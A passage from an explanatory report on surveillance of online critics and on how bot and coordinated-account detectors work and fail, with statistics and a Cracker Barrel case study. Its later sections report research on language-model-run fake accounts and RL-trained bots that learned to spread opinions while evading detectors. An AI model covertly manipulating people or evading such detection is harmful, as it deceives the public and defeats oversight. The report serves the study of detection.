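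Big Brother Watch wants these units closed and chose examples that support its case, so they don't show what share of the reports concerned lawful criticism. The government says that more than 95% of the posts the unit referred to platforms after Russia invaded Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation. That figure doesn't cover reports inside government, which are what the critics mainly object to.

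Twitter found a breach of its rules in only 42% of the unit's referrals, according to figures it gave to Big Brother Watch, although officials said they referred only content that they judged to be both a risk to the public and a breach of the platform's rules. Officials also said they never referred posts by journalists or politicians, but this exemption did not cover academics or campaigners.

### Narratives or individuals?

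The government's main answer is that it tracks narratives, not people. In parliamentary records republished by the website Parallel Parliament, a minister responded to the *Ministry of Truth* findings by saying that the unit "does not monitor individuals", though the material it reviewed might "incidentally" include names and social media handles. The legal basis was a data protection rule that lets public bodies process personal data for tasks in the public interest.

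This is partly convincing, because a search for posts about vaccine passports will return Johnson's tweet without anyone having typed his name. It is much less convincing for de Figueiredo, because an official who describes him as a possible source of misinformation has assessed him personally. The requests for personal data also succeeded, so officials could find at least some records by searching for a person.

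In October 2023 the unit became the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT), a name ministers said better reflected its revised remit, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025). Its internal rules are stricter than its predecessor's public record suggests. Big Brother Watch's *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) explains that analysts must search for content and may not repeatedly target a person, although the same person can turn up in many searches. A minister must agree to any sustained monitoring of a narrative. The team must also hold less personal data, which protects privacy but makes it harder for critics to find out that they were in a report.

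Referrals to platforms fell by 95% after Big Brother Watch published its investigation in January 2023. The group credits its campaign, and bad publicity probably did make officials more careful. But the 95% figure compares referrals with the pandemic years, when there was far more Covid material to refer, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

### The Faculty platform

The software became more capable as the rules tightened. The government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2024), lists a £2,344,378 contract with Faculty, a British AI company, to develop and run the Counter-Disinformation Data Platform from February 2024 to February 2025. Faculty had already received a £1.3 million contract for disinformation work in 2022.

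*Labour will use AI to snoop on “concerning” social media* (Attenborough, 2025) reproduces a Telegraph report about a government AI platform for monitoring social media, based on documents that Big Brother Watch obtained. Analysts would use the platform to find "the most concerning posts" and tell policymakers which ones might need action. During testing, it focused on foreign influence on elections, but according to a project summary it could be "pivoted to focus on any priority area". The government department responsible replied that it looked at themes and trends, never at individuals.

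Nobody outside government can check that reply properly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over the unit, withheld the platform's discovery report and operating model in full when it answered a freedom of information request (DSIT, *Response*, 2024). It argued that details of what the system can do would help hostile states avoid it. That argument is plausible for detection methods but less persuasive for simpler facts, such as whether the platform ranks authors and how long it keeps their names.

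In January 2026 a minister said that Faculty was still developing the platform and that another company, the Global Strategy Network, was supplying analysis of narratives about public safety and national security (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). The Global Strategy Network's contract was worth £1,197,500 and ran to March 2026 (Contracts Finder, 2025). When an MP asked for NSOIT's statutory basis in October 2025, the minister who answered described its remit and its accountability to ministers but named no statute (Parallel Parliament).

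NSOIT's future is now uncertain. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reported that it could bring together work now spread across several departments, but that Burnham had given few details. A month later Pryce (2026), in *It's the Networks, Stupid*, was still urging the government to settle the centre's role. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, quoted the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, as saying the government was "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". When Burnham was mayor of Manchester, the Rapid Response Unit monitored him for criticising the lack of support for businesses during the pandemic.

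A Home Office-linked unit that oversees standards in Prevent, the British counter-extremism scheme, logged 77 "observations" about people critical of the scheme between March 2024 and February 2025. Smith (2026) reports in *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* that most came from X and that others were articles in newspapers such as the Guardian and the Telegraph. The unit filed them as "open-source complaints" and tried to verify the claims. This could be a sensible way for a standards body to learn of failures, but it doesn't explain why the government needs to keep a complainant's name after checking the claim. Smith's organisation couldn't establish who else sees the records or whether software found the posts.

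### Immigration enforcement in the United States

In September 2025 the US government disclosed a five-year, $5.7 million contract with Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to public bodies, to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) licences for Zignal Labs' monitoring software. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* quotes a pamphlet in which Zignal claims that the product analyses over eight billion posts a day and provides "curated detection feeds". That would be sixteen times the daily intake that Cision reports for Brandwatch, though the two companies may count posts differently. Zignal's figure describes how much the software can search, not how many people ICE has looked up.

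The stated user is Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that handles criminal cases such as smuggling and trafficking. A purchase forecast, HigherGov's *Zignal* (2025), describes the tool as critical for improving the "open-source research and locational data" that the branch's operations depend on. The forecast was for a three-year purchase costing $2 million to $5 million, but the final contract was longer and cost somewhat more.

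The forecast gives no search terms, number of users or limit on how long ICE may keep results. It doesn't say whether an agent needs to suspect a crime before looking someone up, or whether criticism of ICE is enough. The same software can find a trafficker's advertisements or the organiser of a protest, so the stated purpose rules out few uses. The public record doesn't show whether ICE has used Zignal against critics.

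YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE asked contractors to watch nine platforms in real time and log criticism of the agency every day, then hired a company called Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined ICE's monitoring programme. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that contractors may track posts about the agency and build profiles that include locations and deleted messages. MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026) also lists psychological profiles.

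These documents show what ICE wanted and allowed, but they are weaker evidence of what contractors delivered. A "psychological profile" based on someone's posts may be little more than guesswork. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that, according to one document, people can opt out by not posting. Someone who wants to criticise ICE in public would have to give up doing so in order to opt out.

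### Monsanto and v-Fluence

Some companies' files on their critics have been more personal than the British reports appear to have been. In May 2019 French media revealed that the public relations agency FleishmanHillard had compiled a list of more than 200 politicians, journalists, scientists, activists and farmers in France for Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller glyphosate. The agency compiled it while the European Union was deciding whether to renew glyphosate's licence. The entries gave each person's employer, job, contact details and sometimes Twitter account, along with scores from 1 to 5 for influence, credibility and support for Monsanto on subjects such as pesticides and genetically modified crops.

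Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, apologised and hired the law firm Sidley Austin to investigate. The firm counted 1,475 people on lists covering several European countries and the EU institutions. It called the lists detailed and methodical, but found no evidence that they were illegal.

In July 2021, France's data protection regulator fined Monsanto €400,000, mainly because the company hadn't told people that it held their data. Monsanto also lacked a proper data protection contract with its agency. The regulator accepted that lobbyists may keep files, without consent, on people who can reasonably expect the industry to contact them. But lobbyists have to tell those people about the files, and the people can then object.

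Jay Byrne, a former Monsanto communications executive, founded v-Fluence in Missouri. In September 2024, Lighthouse Reports, the Guardian and other outlets revealed that the company ran a private online network profiling more than 500 scientists, campaigners, politicians and writers it regarded as opponents of pesticides or genetically modified crops. Some profiles included home addresses, phone numbers and details of relatives, including children, along with unflattering claims about the person.

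More than 1,000 people had access to the network, including executives of agrochemical companies and over 30 US government officials. A research institute with funding from the US aid agency paid v-Fluence about $400,000 between 2013 and 2019 for work that included countering critics of modern farming methods in Africa and Asia. Byrne rejected the reporting as misleading and full of errors. In early 2025, v-Fluence said it had closed the profile service.

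Monsanto's agency scored people to help the company decide whom to approach. Members of v-Fluence's network could read a critic's profile before deciding how to treat the critic's research or an invitation to speak. The person profiled would have had no chance to correct a mistake.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who was profiled | What was stored | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
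| British disinformation units | MPs, academics, journalists, campaigners and members of the public | Posts and comments, often with names or handles, in reports on false information | Officials, contractors and some soldiers | One unit closed and another got a new name and stricter rules; monitoring continues |
| Prevent standards unit | People and organisations critical of Prevent | 77 "observations", mostly posts on X | The unit; other readers unknown | Disclosure after an appeal to the information regulator |
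| ICE and Zignal | Not public | Not public; the forecast mentions location data | Homeland Security Investigations | A contract lasting until about 2030 |
| Monsanto | More than 200 people in France, 1,475 across Europe | Jobs, contact details and scores from 1 to 5 | Monsanto and its agency | An apology, an outside review and a €400,000 fine |
| v-Fluence | More than 500 critics of pesticides or modified crops | Biographies and criticism, in some cases home addresses and relatives | A network of more than 1,000 people | Press exposure and closure of the profile service |

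In every case where the contents are known, people learned of their files through journalists, campaigners or legal requests, and the organisations had not told them beforehand.

### When does the work need a name?

Threats to staff are the best reason to keep a file on a named person. If someone posts the home address of Tarrow's plant manager and promises to burn the house down, the company and the police need to know who wrote it, where they are and whether they have made threats before. The Pentagon police could reasonably want the same information. Such a file starts with a threat and can be closed when the danger has passed. A list of everyone who is angry with Tarrow would be less useful, because the one dangerous person would be hard to find among thousands of harmless ones.

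Investigating foreign interference requires detailed records of accounts, including when they post and what they share, but often no real person is behind the name. Viginum, the French agency that does this work, acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or other coordinated deception. Its deputy head told Martin's publication that it doesn't investigate domestic actors or decide whether a claim is true. This limit is hard to keep because analysts can't always tell at first whether an account is foreign, so they will have to examine some that turn out to belong to ordinary citizens. They can delete those records afterwards. An analyst would have no such doubt about a tweet that a known British campaigner signed and that linked to a parliamentary petition.

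The case for monitoring health rumours is also sound. DCMS cites a study in which people who read one false story about a contact-tracing app became 5% less willing to download it. Officials who want to correct such a story need its wording, an estimate of how many people have seen it and some idea of where it is spreading. They can get all this without keeping most authors' names.

Prominent critics are a harder case because their expertise can be a reason for ministers to hear them. A summary of de Figueiredo's objection without his name would have left that reason out. Press offices have always given ministers cuttings with names in them, and the government described the Rapid Response Unit as "essentially like a digital cuttings service". But a minister who may decide to answer de Figueiredo's argument when it appears in a press summary has a reason to ignore it when it appears in a report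 on misinformation.

Lobbyists also need names, to know whom to call. Monsanto could have lawfully kept most of its list if it had told the people on it, though some would have objected and the scores would have been embarrassing. It is much harder to think of an honest use for v-Fluence's notes on critics' relatives. They have no bearing on whether a pesticide is safe, and they would help someone who wanted to intimidate a scientist.

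Tarrow needs the former worker's name to ask what happened at the fire doors, but it can count the other posts about the doors without knowing who wrote them.

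## How coordinated fake accounts are detected

A bot score estimates only whether software runs an account. Of the 10,000 accounts discussing the Tarrow boycott, 1,200 got a high bot score. This doesn't show that 12% of Tarrow's critics are fake, because an account can be automated without being fake, and people run many fake accounts themselves.

### Automated, fake or coordinated?

An investigator has to ask separately whether software runs an account, whether the account hides who is behind it, and whether it acts together with other accounts. The invented accounts below all post about Tarrow, but the answers differ for each one.

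| Account | Automated? | Hides who runs it? | Acts with others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A food safety service that posts every recall notice and describes itself as a bot | Yes | No | No |
| A public relations employee posing as a happy customer | No | Yes | No |
| Forty union members who paste the same message under their own names | No | No | Yes |
| Ten paid workers who run 200 personas (fictional people) between them | No | Yes | Yes |
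| A program that runs 200 personas | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires a deliberate intent to deceive, so only the last two rows qualify. The union members hide nothing, although software that only looks for matching posts would flag them first.

Posts contain good evidence of automation and coordination, but much weaker evidence of who writes them. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had good results finding coordinated accounts but only limited success telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. Searching for coordinated groups will also miss a fake account that operates alone.

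### How a bot score works

Developers train a bot detector on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. The detector measures features of each account, such as its age, its number of followers and the hours at which it posts, and finds the combinations that best separate the two groups. It scores a new account by how closely it resembles the bots rather than the humans. A worker on Tarrow's night shift who opened an account last week, never added a photograph and posts about the fire at 3 a.m. could easily score high.

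The best-studied detector is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, Botometer used more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, friends, network, timing, language and emotions to give the account a score from 0 to 1. Users chose a threshold, most often 0.5, above which they called an account a bot. Botometer is past its peak use, but its record is still the best public evidence on how such scores fail.

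In laboratory tests, version 4 reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't measure what share of flagged accounts are really bots.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. They also used a labelled set from Botometer's own developers. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

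The tool's AUC was 0.93 when the human accounts belonged to US politicians, but only 0.77 when they belonged to German ones. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled their full data so that 15% of accounts were bots, roughly the share that the tool's developers had estimated for Twitter. At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to humans and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When German politicians were the only humans in the sample, 76% of the flagged accounts belonged to humans.

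Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked 27 politicians whom Botometer had classed as bots and found signs of automation in only one, who had set her Facebook posts to also appear on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Scores also changed over time, and 27% of the newly collected bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Version 4 of Botometer fixed some of these problems, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought it was still weak in other languages.

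Part of the problem is the labelled data. Hays and Schutzman (2023) showed in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that a few simple yes-or-no rules could nearly match the best detectors on most available datasets. If a team collects its bots from a spam network and its humans from verified celebrities, a rule about follower counts may separate them almost perfectly, but it would be useless for telling a fake Tarrow customer from a real one. Detectors in the study also did poorly on datasets they hadn't seen, even after training on several others combined.

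### The base-rate calculation

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if the base rate, the true share of accounts that are fake, is low. Suppose 5% of 100,000 accounts are fake, and a test correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real accounts. It would flag 4,500 fake accounts and 9,500 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
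| Real accounts | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

If 5,000 of 100,000 accounts are fake, a test that correctly classifies 90% of both fake and real accounts will flag 14,000 accounts, nearly three times the true number of fakes. Only 4,500 of those flags, or 32%, are correct, because the 10% error rate among the 95,000 real accounts produces 9,500 false flags. If half the accounts were fake, about 90% of the same test's flags would be correct. Researchers often test detectors on data with roughly equal numbers of fake and real accounts, which makes the flags look far more reliable than they would be in an ordinary discussion.

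Anyone who knows the test's error rates can correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the test catches, and specificity is the share of real accounts that it correctly leaves alone:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. The correction recovers the number of fakes but does not identify which of the flagged accounts are fake.

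If Tarrow's software has the same error rates, the estimated share of fake accounts falls from the observed 12% to (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 2.5%. About 250 of the 10,000 accounts would be fake. The software would have flagged 225 of them, along with 975 real people's accounts.

That estimate depends heavily on the specificity. At 88%, false alarms alone would produce all 1,200 flags and the corrected share would be zero, while at 95% the share would be about 8%. Tarrow would therefore need to know the specificity to within a percentage point or two for accounts like those in its own discussion. A seller's figure from a different population is not reliable enough, as the gap between US and German politicians shows. The press still reports uncorrected shares, as it did when the US restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo in 2025.

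A raw count of flagged accounts can also be too low. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures imply that if 15,000 of 100,000 accounts were bots, Botometer would have flagged only about 5,100 accounts at the 0.76 threshold, and some 2,100 of those would have been humans.

### Building a coordination network

A paid worker who writes every post by hand may get a low bot score. To catch ten of them working together, analysts compare accounts with each other.

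The analyst first chooses a trace, a kind of action that coordinated accounts are likely to share. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) uses five: reposting the same posts, linking to the same websites, using the same hashtags, reposting the same source within a short time, and writing similar text. The method assumes that authentic users act independently and so overlap little, which is not true of the forty union members.

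The next step is to measure how similar each pair of accounts is. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, set out a typical calculation. They count how often each account used each hashtag, link or reposted item, then multiply each count by a weight that is higher for rare items:

weight = ln(1 + number of accounts / number of accounts that used the item)

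Suppose 5,000 of Tarrow's 10,000 accounts use the boycott hashtag, while only ten link to a certain obscure blog. The hashtag gets a weight of ln 3, about 1.1, and the blog gets ln 1,001, about 6.9. Two accounts that both link to the blog therefore have much more in common than two that both use the hashtag.

The similarity of two accounts is the cosine between their lists of weighted counts, the same measure that software uses to compare the meanings of posts. Suppose Anna uses the hashtag twice and links to the blog once, while Ben uses the hashtag twice and links once to a different blog that is just as obscure. Their similarity is 0.8 on raw counts but only about 0.09 with the weights, because they share only a hashtag that half the accounts in the discussion use.

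### Comparing the result with chance

A high similarity may still mean little, since two people who post hundreds of times about one subject will use many of the same items. Silva and colleagues shuffle the data to estimate how much similarity chance would produce. The computer assigns items to accounts at random, without changing each account's number of posts or each item's popularity. It draws 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels. The p-value is the share of these that are at least as high as the real similarity, so a small p-value means chance would rarely produce so much overlap.

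In data from a Cuban campaign, a fixed cut-off for hashtag similarity would have flagged many pairs of people who just post a lot. Two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would have produced a similarity at least that high less than 1% of the time for the pair that posted little, but more than 90% of the time for the pair that posted heavily. For two equally active accounts, the typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 at ten uses of a hashtag to more than 0.9 at 500.

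The software can then combine traces. If a pair of accounts has a p-value of 0.05 for links and 0.04 for hashtags, Silva and colleagues multiply the two values to get 0.002. They use the product only to rank accounts, since it isn't a true probability. People who share a link often share the hashtag that came with it, so the two traces aren't independent.

Similar timing has to be compared separately with what would happen by chance. If the evening news shows the Tarrow video at eight, hundreds of strangers will share it by ten past. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compared four ways of estimating how much simultaneous sharing to expect without coordination. One preserves only the period in which each account was active. Another preserves each account's daily routine, so two people who both post at lunchtime don't look suspicious. A third preserves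 the rise and fall of attention to each item, which would account for the surge after the evening news.

Iannucci and colleagues studied 26 known campaigns and seven kinds of action, such as reposting or replying. In theory, detection should be easy for between 36% and 84% of the combinations of campaign and action, depending on how chance is defined. A strict definition helps keep ordinary users who react to the same event from being flagged, but it also treats some real coordination as chance.

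A comparison group of ordinary users can overturn a finding. Earlier studies had suggested that different states were coordinating their campaigns with each other. According to Iannucci and colleagues, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* added ordinary accounts as a control and found no statistical evidence of coordination between states.

### Keeping the strong links and inspecting the groups

The analyst next removes the weaker links between accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) began with 49,333 accounts that somewhat resembled at least one other. For each of five traces, including similar images, the researchers kept only the strongest 1 in 100,000 links, then merged the results. That left 11 groups containing 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the original accounts. They examined each group by hand and found, for example, accounts that had pasted the same text template.

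Such a strict cut-off makes the results less likely to include ordinary users. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) similarly kept only strong links, and then only accounts that resembled many others, because researchers had not tried the method on TikTok before. But a strict cut-off also misses campaigns with weaker links, so the other 98.9% of accounts on X are not necessarily genuine.

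Someone still has to look at what the groups posted and decide whether they are deceiving anyone. The forty union members would form a tight group at this stage, and a glance at their profiles might be enough to tell. Ten paid workers with convincing personas would be harder to judge.

Untrained people aren't very good at recognising bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. The researchers scored people's reports of suspected bots with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if someone finds most of the bots and accuses few humans. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44, a difference that could easily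 be chance.

People aged 35 or over scored 0.57 and younger people 0.34, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and non-native speakers 0.15, perhaps because native speakers knew more about the US policies that the bots were promoting. Only 86 participants were active, so these comparisons involve small groups. Combining people's reports with automatic detection worked better than either alone, which is a good reason to keep human review even when individual reviewers make many mistakes.

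### Tests on campaigns with known accounts

To measure how many fake accounts a method misses, researchers need a list of fake accounts identified by other means. South Korea offers an unusually good case. Its intelligence service ran a secret Twitter campaign around the 2012 presidential election, and when prosecutors later took its agents to court, the court records named accounts they had used. Keller, Schoch and colleagues used these records in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2019) to study how the agents worked while posing as ordinary citizens.

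The same research team later reviewed about 20,000 accounts from several campaigns. GESIS's *It’s not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* reports that between 0 and 18% of the accounts, depending on the campaign, regularly posted more than 50 tweets a day, a common rule of thumb for automation. That rule would have missed at least 82% of the accounts in every campaign. Court records from the South Korean case also described people running the accounts. These campaigns show that a low bot count is poor evidence that a discussion is free of manipulation, although they predate today's language models, so the share of automated accounts may well be higher now.

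Most other lists come from platforms, which publish the accounts they have removed and attributed to a campaign. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine such campaigns linked to six states. The average AUC was about 0.75. The method separated one Venezuelan campaign from ordinary accounts almost perfectly and scored 0.97 on the Cuban one. It scored 0.34 on one Iranian campaign, worse than guessing, because the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the fake ones.

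Even these results cover only accounts that posted enough to analyse. Each account needed at least ten suitable posts and had to share at least ten different items that other accounts also used. About half of the 9,822 campaign accounts met both conditions, compared with under 4% of the ordinary ones, so half the accounts in the final test were fake. That is a far higher share than Tarrow could expect among its critics.

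Iannucci and colleagues found a more basic problem with treating a cluster as proof. Their software found unusually dense groups in almost every network, whether or not the groups matched the campaign. Under one definition of chance, the campaign was theoretically undetectable in ten cases. The software returned a significantly dense group in all ten, but only one of those groups contained more campaign accounts than a random selection likely would have. In another test, which combined all seven kinds of action, campaign accounts typically made up only 4 to 22% of the returned group.

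They also worked out when a campaign is too small or too subtle for any method to find reliably. They measure a campaign's signal by how surprising the timing of its pairs is on average, with 0 meaning no more than chance. For a small group of k accounts among n, the signal has to exceed roughly:

minimum signal = √(2 × ln(n / k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, detecting a campaign of 200 requires a signal of about 0.20, and detecting a campaign of 50 requires about 0.47. Ten people running five accounts each could therefore go undetected while behaving in a way that would expose a larger group. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that all the campaign's accounts behave alike and that each pair of accounts provides independent evidence. Combining several kinds of action should lower the signal needed for detection. It helped in the real data, but less than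 the theory predicted, because different parts of a campaign often did different things.

The platforms' lists have their own bias, because they include only campaigns that the platforms have caught. A detector with excellent results on such a list may be good mainly at finding campaigns that are easy to detect. Simple timing methods worked best on the 26 campaigns. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that those campaigns made little effort to blend in, or that the way researchers sampled the ordinary accounts made them easier to tell apart from the campaign accounts.

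Detection is also harder because honest groups coordinate too. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) compared state campaigns with four groups of other accounts and found some coordination in all of them. Political groups showed patterns much like those of the campaigns. The paper recommended treating coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no classifier would count legitimate activists as part of a disinformation campaign.

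### Accounts run by language models

Copied text used to be one of the easiest signs of coordination to find, but a language model can write a different post for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detection. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the Israel-Gaza and Iran-Israel conflicts and added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels. Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the campaign channels' posts. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts pushing a fictional claim. Because the researchers knew which channels were fake, they could calculate an AUC for each signal.

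| Signal | Best conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 when all channels posted the same text | 0.36–0.53 when each posted its own version |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 when posts shared a link | No better than guessing without one |
| Posting in the same two-minute periods | 0.95–0.97 when channels posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts were spread over six hours |
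| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded claims about a named organisation | 0.74–0.80 for vague claims; 0.63 for a five-channel campaign |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one post a day and vague claims |

Comparing texts by meaning was the most robust method. It detected the busier campaigns even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, because the software compared embeddings, which are similar for a sentence and its translation.

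The figures for quieter campaigns make the detector look better than it is. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel at most. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, that would mean about 8 correct flags and 32 false ones.

The false flags were also unevenly distributed. In that test, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording during the Iran-Israel war, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that pass on the same news agency reports naturally resemble each other, and a monitoring company that tunes its software to find quiet campaigns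 could accuse one political community much more than another.

Another approach is to look for signs of AI writing in each post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. The models received a description of each user, sometimes with examples of the user's earlier conversations, and wrote a reply where the real user had written one. Three general-purpose detectors scored AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.68 on single posts. A detector the team trained on such imitations scored 0.97.

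The team's best detector fell to 0.72 on posts from Fox8-23, a collection of real AI-run Twitter accounts, and the three general-purpose detectors fell to between 0.54 and 0.59. Single posts are short, so they give a detector little text to analyze. The accounts in Fox8-23 may be easier to detect than most, since researchers found them through posts that revealed they were bots.

Detectors that look at a whole account do much better in tests. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined an account's profile, text and pattern of activity, and reported accuracies of 98.46% on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on the simulated BotSim-24 dataset. To measure the pattern, it represented each account's history as a string of letters for original posts, reposts and replies, then compressed the string like a computer file. Repetitive activity compresses to a smaller size than a person's more varied activity.

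These results may not carry over to a live discussion. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from several older collections, some dating from 2017 to 2019, while the bots came from a separate search. The detector also uses each account's creation date, so it could have learned partly to tell the collections apart, a problem Hays and Schutzman had found in earlier datasets. Even if it correctly classified 98.46% of both fake and real accounts, 23% of the accounts it flagged would be real in a population with 5% fakes.

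The models in these experiments are also well behind today's best, so the detection rates may be too optimistic for new campaigns.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran their campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. All the detectors failed because the simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did. In some runs, ordinary channels saw the campaign's posts and began repeating its claims in their own words. The detector that compared meanings then flagged many of these channels as part of the campaign. Someone who believes and repeats a false story about Tarrow could therefore look like one of the accounts that invented it.

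## How bot findings are used in public disputes

Suppose Tarrow's spokesperson tells a reporter that bots run 12% of the accounts behind the soup boycott. The directors now have a reason to put off the question of the fire doors, and the reporter has a fresher story than a factory fire. The former worker who filmed the doors may have to convince people that their account is real before anyone discusses the video.

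An accurate figure for bot activity would be worth publishing, because journalists often treat a surge of posts as a measure of public anger. But Tarrow's 12% is the raw share flagged as bots, and correcting for false alarms could lower it to 2.5% or even zero. PeakMetrics and Cyabra both published uncorrected figures like this after a dispute over a restaurant logo.

### The Cracker Barrel figures

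On 19 August 2025 Cracker Barrel, a US chain of country-style restaurants, introduced a plain logo without its old man leaning on a barrel. Fortune (2025) reported that many people objected online, including Donald Trump Jr., and that some threatened a boycott. The company first thanked its critics for their "heartfelt voices". Bloomberg's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025) reported that it brought the old logo back on 26 August.

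The bot figures came out after that decision. PeakMetrics shared its analysis with the Wall Street Journal, and Cyabra published its own in *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis*.

| Firm | What it counted | Period | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | A sample of 52,000 posts on X | First 24 hours | 44.5% |
| PeakMetrics | Posts in that sample about a boycott | First 24 hours | 49% |
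| PeakMetrics | More than 2 million posts on X | 19 August to 5 September | 24% |
| Cyabra | "Thousands" of profiles, mainly on X | Not stated | 21% |

PeakMetrics counted posts and Cyabra counted profiles, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. If 20 bots post ten times each and 80 people post three times each, bots make up 20% of the profiles but write about 45% of the posts.

Neither firm's public article lists the accounts or gives the detector's error rates or threshold. Readers of Cyabra's *Cracker Barrel Backlash Amplified by Fake Profiles* must fill in a contact form to get the full report. PeakMetrics doesn't explain how it chose its sample, which matters because there were so many posts on the subject. MarTech's *The real story behind Cracker Barrel’s rebrand* puts the rate on 20 August at about 400 posts a minute, enough to produce 52,000 posts in little more than two hours.

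### Did bots cause the backlash?

PeakMetrics found that people running meme and activist accounts with large followings were among the first to call the logo "woke". It claims that bots then "manufactured" the scale of the backlash, not that they started the criticism. It found no evidence that a foreign state was involved.

Even if every flag were correct, people would still have written about 1.5 million of the posts in the larger set. It would also help to know what share of posts the same software flags on an ordinary day. A rate of 24% would be unremarkable if the software usually flags 20% of posts about restaurant chains, but unusual if it usually flags 5%. Neither PeakMetrics nor Cyabra gives this comparison, although Cyabra advises its readers to establish what normal activity looks like.

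PeakMetrics also relies on wording, and calls the identical phrasing it found in 70% of the boycott posts "a clear marker of templated content". But people who join a boycott repeat its slogan on purpose, and a repost copies the original word for word. PeakMetrics doesn't say whether it counted reposts or how long a phrase had to be. Carter (2025), in *The Scoop*, cites the Journal's list of warning signs, including duplicate messages and repeated reposting. A detector that uses those signs will tend to report more bots in any boycott than in ordinary conversation.

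The 49% figure also rests on few posts. Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say* reports that about 1,000 posts called for a boycott on the first day, so PeakMetrics flagged about 490 of them. Some accounts posted the same message 10 to 20 times. The difference between 49% and the overall 44.5% is about 45 posts, which three or four such accounts could have written.

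Carter's better reason to take the bots seriously is that automated posts can push a subject into the trending lists, where politicians and other prominent people find it and turn it into a real crisis. This may have happened to Cracker Barrel, since Senator Marsha Blackburn and Donald Trump joined in later. PeakMetrics would need to show that the automated posts came before the subject took off and that it wouldn't have taken off without them. The large accounts that criticised the logo early could have started the trend on their own.

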